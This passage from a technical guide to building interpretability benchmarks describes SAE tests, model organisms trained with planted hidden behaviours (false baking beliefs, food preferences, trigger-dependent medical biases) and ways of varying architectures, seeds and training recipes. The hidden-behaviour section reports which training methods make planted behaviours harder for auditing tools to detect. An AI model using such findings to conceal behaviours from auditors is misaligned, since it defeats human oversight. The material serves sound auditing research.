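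Probes recovered the concepts much better than SAEs did, as expected, since probes receive the labels. The probes' performance declined only once the correlation between two concepts reached about 0.5. Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread across many features, and adding more features brought diminishing returns only after at least ten. A benchmark that accepted only one feature per concept would therefore have given most of these SAEs lower scores, even though their features contained the information.

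The researchers then steered the models, which means changing a feature's strength and observing the effect. They measured selectivity as

selectivity = |change in the intended concept| / sum of |changes in the other concepts|

where each change is in the log-probability that a probe on the final layer assigns to the concept. For basic SAEs on Pythia-70M, the average was 0.30, so the unwanted changes were typically more than three times as large in total as the intended one. Yet steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The features did not interfere with each other, but each one still affected several concepts.

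A test of sentiment alone would have missed these side effects, which is a good reason to label several concepts at once. However, four concepts in formulaic sentences are a narrow sample of language. A designer who wants the network itself to learn the correlations could train a new model on such sentences. This is an inference from the design, and the study did not try it.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

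For language models, researchers usually train a model organism, which is a model trained to show a known behaviour so that they can test whether tools find it. AuditBench and various auditing games use model organisms. Most researchers make them by fine-tuning a finished chat model on a small data set about one behaviour, which is called narrow fine-tuning.

Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that make the planted behaviour too easy to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how Minder and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences. Amplifying this average and adding it to the activations was often enough to reveal the behaviour. A tool might therefore do well on these models by detecting a side effect of the fine-tuning, but fail on a model that acquired the same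 behaviour through ordinary training.

To find out how much the training recipe matters, Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 models, each to show one of three harmless behaviours. Some treated eight false claims about baking as true, such as that cakes need an oven at 450°F and butter straight from the freezer. Others favoured Italian dishes whenever food came up, or mentioned submarines in any military context. The base models were OLMo2-1B, whose training data are all public, and Gemma-3-1B.

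They used seven training methods. The first three rows of this table each cover two methods, one that uses only the behaviour's data and one that adds an equal amount of unrelated data.

| Method | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | Chats in which the answers show the behaviour |
| Synthetic documents | Articles, adverts and other texts that contain the behaviour indirectly |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which the preferred answer shows the behaviour |
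| Integrated DPO | The base model's original preference training, with less than 2.5 per cent of the data changed or added |

Integrated DPO is the most realistic of these methods, because it approximates what would have happened if the original training data had contained the behaviour. The other methods add the behaviour after training has finished.

### Matching the behaviour rate

A tool may find a behaviour more easily in one model than in another because the first model shows it more often. To control for this, Szablewski and colleagues measured the behaviour rate, the share of answers that show the behaviour when the prompt is on the relevant subject. They used 435 prompts for each behaviour and had a language model judge the answers. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until variants with the same behaviour had similar rates. Almost all the variants had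 rates within 6 percentage points of the integrated variant's.

The rates still differed between behaviours. In the OLMo models, they were about 30 per cent for the baking beliefs (up from 3 per cent in the unmodified model), 12 per cent for Italian food (up from 3) and 75 per cent for submarines (up from 21). Equal rates also took very different amounts of training. OLMo learned the submarine behaviour from 368 preference pairs when they were added after its normal training, while the integrated version was trained on 385,283 pairs, nearly all of them ordinary.

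The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 prompts about other subjects, where they showed the planted behaviour only 0.14 per cent of the time on average. They then gave a language model samples of each organism's ordinary output and asked it to guess the behaviour. It guessed fairly well for the OLMo submarine models trained on synthetic documents, so the researchers left those out of the main results. Success on them would have revealed little about tools that read activations.

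### How much the recipe matters

The main experiments tested four tools, all with access to the original model so that they could work with differences in activations. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering means adding the average activation difference back into the model and reading what the model writes. The logit lens translates activations from inside the network directly into the words they favour, and the Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for changes that later layers would make.

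For the activation oracles, the researchers collected these differences on 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour. The oracle described the differences, and another language model that had not been told the behaviour guessed it from the descriptions. The judges who scored the guess were also language models, and they were given the correct answer.

Scores varied widely between training methods even when behaviour rates were matched. No method consistently produced the easiest models to interpret, and the ranking changed between behaviours and tools. The most consistent pattern was that integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering. The logit lens was an exception, since it worked fairly well on the integrated Italian-food model.

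Szablewski and colleagues trained another 96 models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. The teachers were the models they had already trained, plus ordinary models given written instructions to show the behaviour. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, to prevent traits from passing between them through hidden signals in the data.

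Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3 per cent of the time in students of trained teachers and 41.1 per cent of the time in the directly trained models. The teacher's own training made a large difference.

| Model | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Models trained with integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
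| Students of teachers trained with either kind of DPO | 5.6% |

One possible explanation is that the original fine-tuning data sound unnatural, while a student sees the behaviour only among the teacher's normal answers. Distillation from a DPO teacher makes a hard test without requiring the base model's full training data. The comparison is most complete for activation oracles, because the researchers tried the other three tools on only some of the students, with similar results.

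Changing the base model sometimes changed which training methods were easiest to interpret. The rankings of the methods for OLMo and Gemma were similar for Italian food but differed substantially for the baking beliefs. When the researchers replaced the submarine examples with artificially generated ones, the resulting models were generally harder to interpret at the same behaviour rate. Shuffling the training data had little effect, but the researchers tested this only on the baking models. Most tools could barely interpret those models, so the scores had little room to vary.

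Activation oracles scored much better on some Italian-food models than on others when they had access to the original model, but without it their scores were roughly the same for every training method. The tools generally did worse without the original model, which is a concern because many real models have no obvious version to compare them with.

SAEs did so poorly that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. They estimated the noise in each score by applying the judge for one behaviour to models trained to have a different one. With SAEs, only one of 12 Gemma models scored above this noise on unrelated prompts. The result concerns one set of SAE features at one layer of a small model, so it doesn't show that SAEs would fail elsewhere. All the organisms had about a billion weights and harmless behaviours, so results might differ for larger models that deceive people.

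### Checking that the model still works normally

Two model organisms that show the planted behaviour equally often can differ in other ways. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two baking models that hold the same false beliefs equally often, but one of them repeats itself in ordinary conversation. A tool's score on a model damaged in this way may not carry over to models that people use.

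They suggest that designers first check whether the behaviour depends on its trigger, by comparing prompts that contain the trigger with matched prompts that don't. The remaining checks compare the organism with its base model, on a scale where 1 means the two are indistinguishable.

| Property | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Organism's accuracy / base model's accuracy |
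| Chat quality | MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers | Organism's grade / base model's grade |
| Natural reasoning | A language model tries to tell the two models' written reasoning apart | 2 × (1 − judge's accuracy) |
| Natural activations | Another tool turns the activation difference into words | 1 − share of words related to the behaviour |

The first three scores have a maximum of 1. For example, an organism scores 1 if the judge identifies the source of the reasoning half the time, which is no better than guessing, and 0.5 if the judge is right 75 per cent of the time. Organisms for a special field, such as medicine, can also be tested in that field.

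When training has damaged a model, Wang and colleagues propose merging it with its base:

W = (1 − q) × W(base) + q × W(trained)

W stands for the model's weights and q is a number from 0 to 1. With q = 0.8, a weight that is 2 in the base model and 3 in the trained model becomes 2.8. Lowering q restores more of the base model's abilities but eventually removes the planted behaviour.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B models with planted medical biases. The models were too ready to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommend aggressive treatment for young patients or choose low doses for Asian patients. In half of the training cases that contained the trigger, the biased answer was also medically correct. If it had always been correct, the model could have given every rewarded answer while ignoring the patient's age, sex or race. Training on biased answers that were always wrong would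 have damaged the model's medical knowledge too much.

For one model with the age bias, reducing q raised medical accuracy from 82 to 97 per cent of the base model's. The bias was as frequent at q = 0.8 as before merging, but fell below the required level at 0.6. Across the suite, merging raised the average of all the scores only slightly, from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias and by 0.005 or less for the other two. Only 58 of 315 merged candidates showed the bias often enough with the trigger and rarely enough without it, compared with 34 of 72 unmerged DPO models. A designer who uses merging should therefore try several values of q and retest the behaviour each time.

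The choice of training objective made a bigger difference. DPO preserved much more medical accuracy than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the desired answers. The researchers suspected this was because DPO penalises departures from the base model. But adding a similar penalty to supervised fine-tuning did not preserve any more of the model's abilities.

### What changed when researchers retrained Pando

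Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 models from Pando, the benchmark that plants simple decision rules. These models use details such as a car's price and brand to decide whether to recommend buying it. The new versions learned the same rules as the originals, but through DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning, and had to follow them at least 95 per cent of the time. Average chat quality rose from 86 to 94 per cent of the base model's level, and the score for natural reasoning rose from 0.47 to 0.88.

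The researchers then gave the output of nine tools and baselines to a language model, which tried to work out each rule. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Together, the changes in the four scores explained 25 per cent of the variation in its improvement, beyond what rule complexity explained. Circuit tracing showed a weaker relationship that depended on individual models, and most of the others showed no clear one.

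One car model's rule, for example, depended mainly on the brand. Before retraining, the language model used the logit lens and proposed a rule about price alone in four of five attempts. After retraining, it proposed a rule that included both brand and price in four of five attempts, and accuracy on new cars rose from 0.56 to 0.76.

Comparing each rule before and after retraining keeps the rule's difficulty constant. Comparing the original 80 models with one another would have been misleading, because their rules differed in difficulty. Simple rules are easier to guess, and training a model to follow them does less damage to its general knowledge. Almost every tool therefore did better on models with better general knowledge, and the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for difficulty. The same pattern appeared in a baseline that saw only ten of the model's answers and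 nothing of its internals, so the model's knowledge could not have been helping it.

### Does realism hide a behaviour or expose it?

The two studies seem to disagree. Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often hid the behaviour, while Wang and colleagues found that models closer to their base were easier to read with the logit lens. Wang and colleagues also reran two tools on 19 of the OLMo organisms from the first study and found a correlation of 0.76 between general knowledge and logit-lens success (95 per cent confidence interval 0.39 to 0.92).

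Much of the disagreement comes from whether the tools had access to the original model. The 0.76 correlation applies only when the logit lens reads the organism without its original model. With the original model, the correlation was 0.16, and activation oracles showed no clear relationship either way. The first study's main results all relied on comparisons with the original. A plausible explanation is that subtracting the original model makes everything that narrow training changed stand out, so gentler training leaves less to find. A tool that reads only the organism lacks that comparison, and damage to the model may make its activations harder to read.

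The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it reflects the difference between DPO and supervised fine-tuning. DPO models scored higher on both general knowledge and the logit lens. The logit-lens scores were also tiny. In the submarine models, words that the judge considered relevant received at most 0.09 per cent of the probability. Wang and colleagues' examples include "ships" and "Mines", but also "rail" and "defenders". These examples come from a middle layer at which Szablewski and colleagues had found nothing above the noise level without the original model. The retrained Pando models are better evidence that damage can hinder the logit lens, because in those models the improvement led to more accurate rules.

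The results for the medical models are also mixed. Among models with the race bias, those with higher medical accuracy tended to yield more bias-related words under the Jacobian lens (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender and age biases, those with better chat quality tended to yield fewer such words (−0.40 and −0.49). Designers therefore can't assume that a more realistic organism will be harder or easier to interpret.

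Researchers also disagree about whether mixing unrelated data into the training set makes a behaviour harder to read. According to Szablewski and colleagues, Minder and colleagues found that it reliably did, even with one unrelated example for every ten about the behaviour. In the OLMo models, where half of the mixed data was unrelated, mixing clearly lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

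Matching the behaviour rates may explain part of this. Unrelated data dilute the behaviour, so a mixed model can need more training to show it equally often. The OLMo baking model trained with mixed DPO used 13,504 examples, about half of them on baking, while the unmixed version needed only 2,688. If a study does not match the rates, mixing may make the behaviour harder to find partly by making it weaker. Szablewski and colleagues also later found that about 36 per cent of one of their sources of unrelated data was duplicates, which could have affected the results.

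Wang and colleagues examined the same models and found that mixing in chat data removed some traces and left others. In the Italian-food models trained with DPO, it reduced the share of behaviour-related words in the activation difference from 5.5 per cent to zero. In the baking models trained on synthetic documents, the share was 22.5 per cent without mixing and 25.2 per cent with it. Mixing also introduced new traces. It made the medical models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. After one chat data set was mixed in, 11.1 per cent of the models' reasoning contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5 per cent for the base model. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason. A benchmark could instead include models trained with and without mixing and report their results separately.

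### Building and validating a varied suite

The following procedure combines recommendations from both studies with inferences from the experiments above.

1. **Define the behaviours.** Choose several different kinds, such as a false belief, a preference and a biased decision. For each one, write down the trigger and the response, and prepare matching prompts without the trigger. Keep some behaviours secret until the tests are over.

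2. **Plant each behaviour in several ways.** Use transcripts, synthetic documents and preference pairs on at least two base models. Add integrated training where the base model's data are public, and include students distilled from DPO teachers as a cheap, difficult test. Make some versions with unrelated data and some without.

3. **Match the behaviour rates.** Measure them on prompts that played no part in training, then adjust the amount of training until the versions of each behaviour are close. Publish the rates that remain. Szablewski and colleagues also suggest training each behaviour at several different rates, which would show how much the rate itself affects the tools.

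4. **See what the outputs give away.** Ask someone without access to the activations to identify the behaviour from ordinary conversations. In the medical suite, models with the race bias mentioned it in 79 per cent of the reasoning behind their biased answers, compared with 9 per cent for the age bias, and an auditor who could only talk to the models did much better on race. Report this baseline next to the tools' scores, and separate out any organism whose outputs make the answer obvious.

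5. **Compare each organism with its base model.** Test knowledge, chat quality, reasoning and activations. If one of these has suffered, try DPO or merging, then repeat steps 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues warn against optimising these scores too hard, because they are only indirect measures of realism.

6. **Give every tool the same access.** Specify the prompts and the layers, and say whether the tools receive the original model. Run tools that can work without it under both conditions. Apply each judge to organisms with other behaviours to find out how high a score can be by chance.

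7. **Report every recipe separately.** Compare versions of the same behaviour, so that differences in difficulty between behaviours do not distort the result. If one tool beats another only on models trained with transcripts, limit the claim to those models.

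## Choosing architectures, starting weights and training runs

The networks in a benchmark are a sample, so the results support conclusions only about the population that sample represents. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a trained network by its architecture, its starting weights and its training data. A claim that a tool works on "language models" covers a vast number of combinations of the three, while a typical study examines only a few. Running more prompts on the same networks doesn't add to the number of combinations tested.

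Nobody can draw networks at random from all possible networks. As Trott points out, companies and researchers train models for their own purposes, so the available models are not a representative sample either. A designer can still name the population, such as "language models with under a billion weights, trained on English text", and include networks that differ in the ways its members do. Some suitable collections already exist. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) used ten versions of the 410M Pythia model, each trained from a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training). It also used 25 models from the DataDecide collection, which share an architecture and a training budget but learned from different mixtures of data.

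### What access a tool needs

A benchmark that includes several architectures has to describe a tool's access to the network in terms that apply to all of them. Most tools need no more than four kinds of access: running the network on chosen inputs, reading the numbers at some point in the calculation, replacing them and letting the calculation continue, and obtaining gradients, which estimate how a tiny change at that point would affect the output. Running the network works the same way in every architecture, but the other three raise different problems in different architectures.

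| Access | Transformers | State-space and recurrent models | Mixtures of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Activations at each position in the text | Also a state that carries information forward from earlier positions | Also the choice of experts |
| Write | Replace the activations at one position | Replace the activations or the state, which can affect every later position | Fix the choice of experts or let it change |
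| Gradients | Available, but sometimes misleading | Must pass back through many updates of the state | Cannot show the effect of choosing another expert |

A mixture of experts replaces an MLP block with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each activation to a few of them. Barez and colleagues warn that changing an activation in one layer may change which experts are selected in later layers. If the model's answer then changes, the original activation may have carried the relevant information, or the altered one may have reached a different expert. A benchmark could run each intervention twice, once with the original routing fixed and once with the routing recomputed, and report both results.

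Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Universality* that Mamba, a state-space model, often writes information about a word into its state one position later, through a short convolution that mixes each position with the few before it. A tool that inspects only the word's own position would miss this information. Mamba also has no close counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons, so a benchmark can't require tools to find the same neurons in both architectures.

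Other architectures break different assumptions. Many tools measure effects on the next word, but Barez and colleagues note that diffusion language models fill in words at several positions at once. A benchmark that includes these models would have to define effects on the whole answer instead.

Predictions from gradients can be wrong even in an ordinary transformer. McCann used gradients to predict the effect of replacing each component's activations with their average. In five small transformers trained on the same bracket-matching task, the correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. In one copy of Pythia-70m, it was 0.05. Averaging the gradients along the path from the original value to the replacement raised it to 0.98, although for single components this method is mathematically almost guaranteed to match the measured effects. A tool's score may therefore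 depend on how it uses gradients as well as on whether it has access to them.

### One test on seven architectures

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) show that the same internal test can work across architectures. They trained small models of seven types on associative recall. For example, a model given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" should answer "3", the value that followed the earlier C. The actual task had 32 key-value pairs.

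The researchers corrupted the relevant key, which left the model unable to answer. They then restored the original activations between the first and second layers, one position at a time. If restoring the value's position brought the answer back, the first layer had linked the key to its value there, and the second layer could then look up the link. This two-step mechanism is called induction. If only restoring the final position brought the answer back, the first layer had found the answer by itself.

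| Architecture | Probability of the correct answer | After restoring at the value | After restoring at the final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet | 85% | 1% | 85% |
| Hyena | 30% | 2% | 30% |

These figures are for the largest models. Based, which combines short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, uses the same two steps as the transformer. Mamba does nearly as well with a single layer. The other two architectures, H3 and BaseConv, largely failed to learn the task.

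Even networks with the same architecture can use different mechanisms. A narrower Mamba model did its retrieval in the second layer instead of the first. Without its short convolutions, Mamba didn't learn associative recall, but it did learn the transformer's two-layer method on a related task in which keys and values need not be next to each other. Because neither the task nor the architecture determines the mechanism, a designer has to check the answer key on each trained network.

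To reach Mamba's internal components, Arora and colleagues had to load the trained weights into a plainer version of the software and confirm that the model performed as before. A benchmark should supply such a version, or some tools will fail because of the software rather than the network.

### Tools that see only inputs and outputs

Fully black-box tools assume the least about a network's architecture, because they only need to run the network. One such tool covers each part of a picture in turn and records how far the score for "dog" falls. The same procedure works on a transformer, a state-space model or a system with no neural network in it.

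These tools belong in a benchmark as a baseline, since they show how much another tool gains from access to the internals. They can't establish which mechanism produces an answer, and their findings depend on the inputs tested. A classifier might recognise dolphins by the blue water around them in sea photographs and by their shape elsewhere. A user who tests only sea photographs would miss the second rule.

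A tool can use a network's internals and still work on many architectures. Arora and colleagues read and wrote activations in all seven architectures they studied. They could do this because they described each intervention by layer and position, which every model had, instead of by attention head.

### How training changes what there is to find

Two networks can give the same answers on their training task but represent it differently, depending on how their training began. In rich learning, a network develops new internal features suited to the task, while in lazy learning its weights barely change and it relies on the features its random starting weights provided. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) lists the size of the starting weights and the learning rate among the factors that determine which occurs.

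*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studied this on a task much like the equality task, in which a network decides whether two symbols are the same. In rich networks, the weights for the two symbols came to point in the same or opposite directions. Lazy networks developed no clear structure of this kind, although they could still succeed with enough training examples. A tool that reported these paired weights would therefore be correct for a rich network but wrong for a lazy one.

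The geometry of the activations can differ too. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) trained networks on a version of XOR, using ten sets of starting weights. Rich networks stored the inputs in a few dimensions, while lazy ones spread them across many, in a pattern set by the starting weights. The two kinds also generalised differently to held-out inputs.

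The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, can have a similar effect. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer and faster optimiser. Suppose G is the matrix of weight changes that would increase the error fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. It can be split into U, S and V, where S records how strongly G acts along each of several directions. SGD subtracts a multiple of

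G = USVᵀ

from the weights, while Spectral GD, a simplified Muon, subtracts a multiple of UVᵀ. Leaving out S makes every direction count equally. SGD therefore tends to learn strong patterns first and weak ones later, whereas Spectral GD learns them together.

To see how this affects representations, the researchers built a network with seven input sources and seven outputs. Each source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and each output had to produce the same four answers. All the signals passed through a shared layer. The researchers trained the network on only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output.

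The networks trained with SGD and Spectral GD both learned those 14 combinations perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers on the other combinations, and its shared layer used about four dimensions, as many as the task needs. The Spectral GD network memorised the combinations it had seen, did poorly on the others and used many more dimensions. If a benchmark's answer key is "a shared representation of the four numbers", the key is correct for the SGD network and wrong for the Spectral GD network, even though their training scores are identical.

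A second experiment used handwritten digits with one bright pixel, whose position also revealed the digit. When the researchers made the two clues disagree, the SGD network relied more on the handwriting and the Muon network more on the pixel. But making the pixel brighter during training reversed which optimiser did better on handwriting alone. These tasks are small and artificial, so they don't show how often the choice of optimiser changes what a large language model represents, but they give a designer reason to include more than one optimiser and to check what each network learned.

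### What recurs from seed to seed

Changing only the random seed is a milder test, and some properties change little under it. Trott examined nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. To find attention heads that attend to the previous word, he scored each head by the average share of its attention that went there. He recorded the highest-scoring head in every model at each of 16 checkpoints.

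These heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps. The correlation in how the highest score developed averaged 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The heads' location was much less consistent. In the smallest models, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the result doesn't show that they play the same role in each model.

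He concludes that "the same mechanism" can mean several things. Two networks may have components that perform the same function, form at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, connect to other parts in the same way or correspond to similar regions of weight space. For a benchmark, function is the safest basis for an answer key. If the key specified layer 3, a correct answer would count as wrong for a network that performs the same function in layer 4.

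Other evidence also suggests that models trained from different seeds develop similar overall structure. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how words and attention heads influence each other in four small models during training, and found strikingly similar large-scale patterns in all four. Individual features may still differ between models, so a tool could be reliable about a network's overall organisation but unreliable about its details.

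A training run can fail because of its random seed alone. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight language models that differed only in their starting weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity of 19.0 to 19.7 (lower is better), while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. By one of the paper's measures, a collapsed model looked easier to interpret than a healthy one. The researchers therefore selected models by quality before calculating any interpretability scores. A benchmark that skipped this step could reward a tool for its results on failed models.

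### Separating the network's variation from the tool's

When a tool gives different results on networks trained from two different seeds, the networks may differ or the tool may be unstable. Running the tool repeatedly on the same network helps distinguish these cases. For SAEs, this means training several from different seeds on the same activations. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur across runs, although frequent and clear ones tend to. If the difference between two SAE designs is smaller than the difference between two runs of one design, the benchmark can't show which design is better.

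Measured agreement between seeds also depends on what counts as a match. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 96 SAE seeds and found that individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the low-dimensional subspaces they spanned did reappear. A benchmark that compares single directions would therefore show much more disagreement than one that compares subspaces.

Matching can also make features look more alike than they are. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found average best-match similarities of 0.75 to 0.80 between SAE seeds on four language models, but the seeds shared a data order, which makes them easier to match. The paper also notes that features that respond to the same inputs may play different causal roles. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both the number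 of features with similar directions and the number of matched pairs whose features have the same effect on the output when removed.

McCann's results show why such a check matters. His SAEs failed on other copies of Pythia-70m until he rotated the activations, even though 98 per cent of their features had a reasonably similar partner in the other copy's SAE. The match rate was therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE worked on the other copy. The 98 per cent figure should also be treated with caution, because the rotation was essentially random and should have left most directions nearly perpendicular to their originals.

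Circuit discovery has the same problem. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, kept each trained network fixed and varied everything else. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks, including indirect object identification. A circuit here is a set of connections, or edges, and the Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits:

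J = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

If two circuits have ten edges each and share five, J is 5/15, or 0.33.

They first measured the effect of single edges in GPT-2 small. Even when they measured it exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average, and with a fast gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. They then reran the whole discovery process on altered sets of prompts.

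| Change to the prompts | Average overlap (J) | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a new sample from the same prompts, with repeats | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Generate new prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Reword the prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full network's. Changing the tool's settings had an even larger effect in some cases. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit for comparing years that had an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit. Another combination gave an overlap of 0.071 for indirect object identification.

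Those last figures partly reflect weak circuits. The circuits for indirect object identification had between 3 and 12 edges, so changing a few edges greatly affects the overlap, and all disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of inputs. A better tool might be more stable. The study also concentrated on one family of gradient-based methods, and it notes that instability doesn't prove there are several correct circuits, since a small sample can also cause it. It tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled sets of prompts.

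Random choices in a comparison need repeating as well. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) switched off randomly chosen attention heads in Pythia 1B as a baseline for its own selection. The first random choice gave 36 per cent, while eight others averaged 8 per cent.

### Do different architectures share features?

A benchmark would need fewer architectures if they all learned the same features. The evidence that they do is encouraging, but it depends heavily on how the features are compared. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists how to measure this similarity as an open problem, because the available measures compare different aspects of a representation.

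Wang and colleagues made the most informative comparison of Mamba with a transformer, because they also measured how much models with the same architecture disagree. They trained SAEs with 24,576 features on every layer of Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, two models trained on the same data. They then ran each model on a million tokens and matched every Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with its own.

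| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the SAE's training run | 0.81 |
| Also the Pythia model's seed | 0.76 |
| The architecture, with everything that this changes | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the model's seed did. But individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two architectures. Repeating the experiment with RWKV supported the main result.

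There are two reasons for caution. First, Mamba has 24 layers and this Pythia model has 12, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates in Mamba as in another copy of Pythia, which made a close match more likely. Wang and colleagues also ran the comparison in the other direction, however, and reached the same conclusion. Second, the closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those that respond to a single word or punctuation mark, and complex features matched less well.

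In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) reached a more dramatic conclusion with a weaker design. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on ten million Wikipedia tokens and described 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features as strongly aligned with a Pythia feature. They too measured alignment with the Jaccard index, but applied it to the tokens on which two features were active, with a cut-off of 0.35.

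The highest score for any pair was 0.41, while identical features would score 1. Nagaraj and colleagues based the cut-off on the scores themselves and had no baseline from random pairs. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would both be active on a quarter of them by chance, and would score 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. Sparser unrelated features would score much lower, so we can't tell what a score of 0.35 means without knowing how often the features were active.

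The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that this gives each Mamba feature more possible partners and may inflate the match rate. The smaller dictionary may also force unrelated concepts into one feature, which could explain why some Mamba features looked more mixed than their Pythia partners. Dictionary size affects matching even when the network stays the same. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8 per cent of features matched across seeds in SAEs with 512 features, 87.0 per cent with 4,096 and 54.5 per cent with 32,768, although the largest SAEs also allowed more features to be active at once.

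Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, included the missing baseline. They paired features that were active on the same tokens, then measured whether the paired features had similar geometric relations in both models. For one pair of layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the similarity was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. They usually kept only 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs, after removing those that shared no keyword or responded mainly to spaces and punctuation, so the result describes a selected part of each model. All the models were transformers, and both models in each pair used the same tokenizer, which the matching method requires.

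Separate tests would still be needed even if the architectures shared features. The recall experiment shows that Mamba and a transformer can both represent a word but use different layers to retrieve it. A tool for finding features might therefore transfer between them even if a tool for finding circuits does not.

### Crossing tasks with architectures

An invented example shows how the mix of networks can decide which tool wins. Suppose tool A scores 0.80 on transformers and 0.50 on state-space models, while tool B scores 0.65 on both. If p is the share of transformers in the benchmark, A's average is

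0.80p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.50 + 0.30p

and B's is always 0.65.

| Transformers to state-space models | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Three to one | 0.725 | 0.65 |
| Equal numbers | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| One to three | 0.575 | 0.65 |

The winner changed even though neither tool did, so the designer should publish a score for each architecture. An overall average is useful only if it weights the architectures to match a stated population, such as the models a particular company runs. Someone who uses only transformers should choose A, and someone who can't predict the next architecture may prefer B.

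The separate scores are still misleading if the architectures had different tasks. If all the transformers in the example identified indirect objects and all the state-space models did associative recall, A's lower score on the state-space models might reflect a harder task. Training every architecture on every task (a crossed design) solves this, because the designer can then see whether A does worse on state-space models in general or only on certain tasks. The same applies to training recipes, because the easiest recipes to interpret sometimes differed between OLMo and Gemma.

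Each combination also needs several seeds. Four tasks, three architectures and five seeds make 60 networks, which is realistic for small models. Arora and colleagues trained about 200 models for each experiment. Both tools should run on the same 60 networks, so that the designer can compare them network by network and a difficult seed affects both. The spread of those differences across seeds shows whether tool A would probably still lead after another training run. Where possible, some runs should change only the starting weights and others only the data order, so that the designer can tell which of the two caused a difference.

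Some combinations of architecture and task will fail, as H3 did on associative recall. The designer should set a minimum level of performance before running any tools and report combinations below it as missing, because a tool can't find a mechanism that the network never learned. The average must cover only combinations on which every compared tool was run, since skipping difficult ones could otherwise raise a tool's score.

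The designer should keep some architectures secret until the tools are final. Testing on networks trained from new seeds can show whether developers have tuned a tool to particular networks, but not whether the tool depends on attention heads if every network has them. Developers would know only what access their tools will have, such as reading and writing the input to each layer. A hybrid like Based would be a moderate test, and a recurrent model with no attention would be a harder one. Success on one hidden architecture supports a claim about that type of network but gives limited evidence about others.

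## Scoring features and circuits

A benchmark can score a feature or circuit by changing the parts of the network that a tool identifies and checking whether the output changes as expected. To compare tools that identify different kinds of parts, the designer needs a common submission format. The format affects the ranking because it determines what qualifies as a part and how much each part counts against a tool's score. Scores can also be misleading for reasons unrelated to the tools, so the designer has to test the scoring method before ranking tools with it.

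### Two ways to submit internal parts

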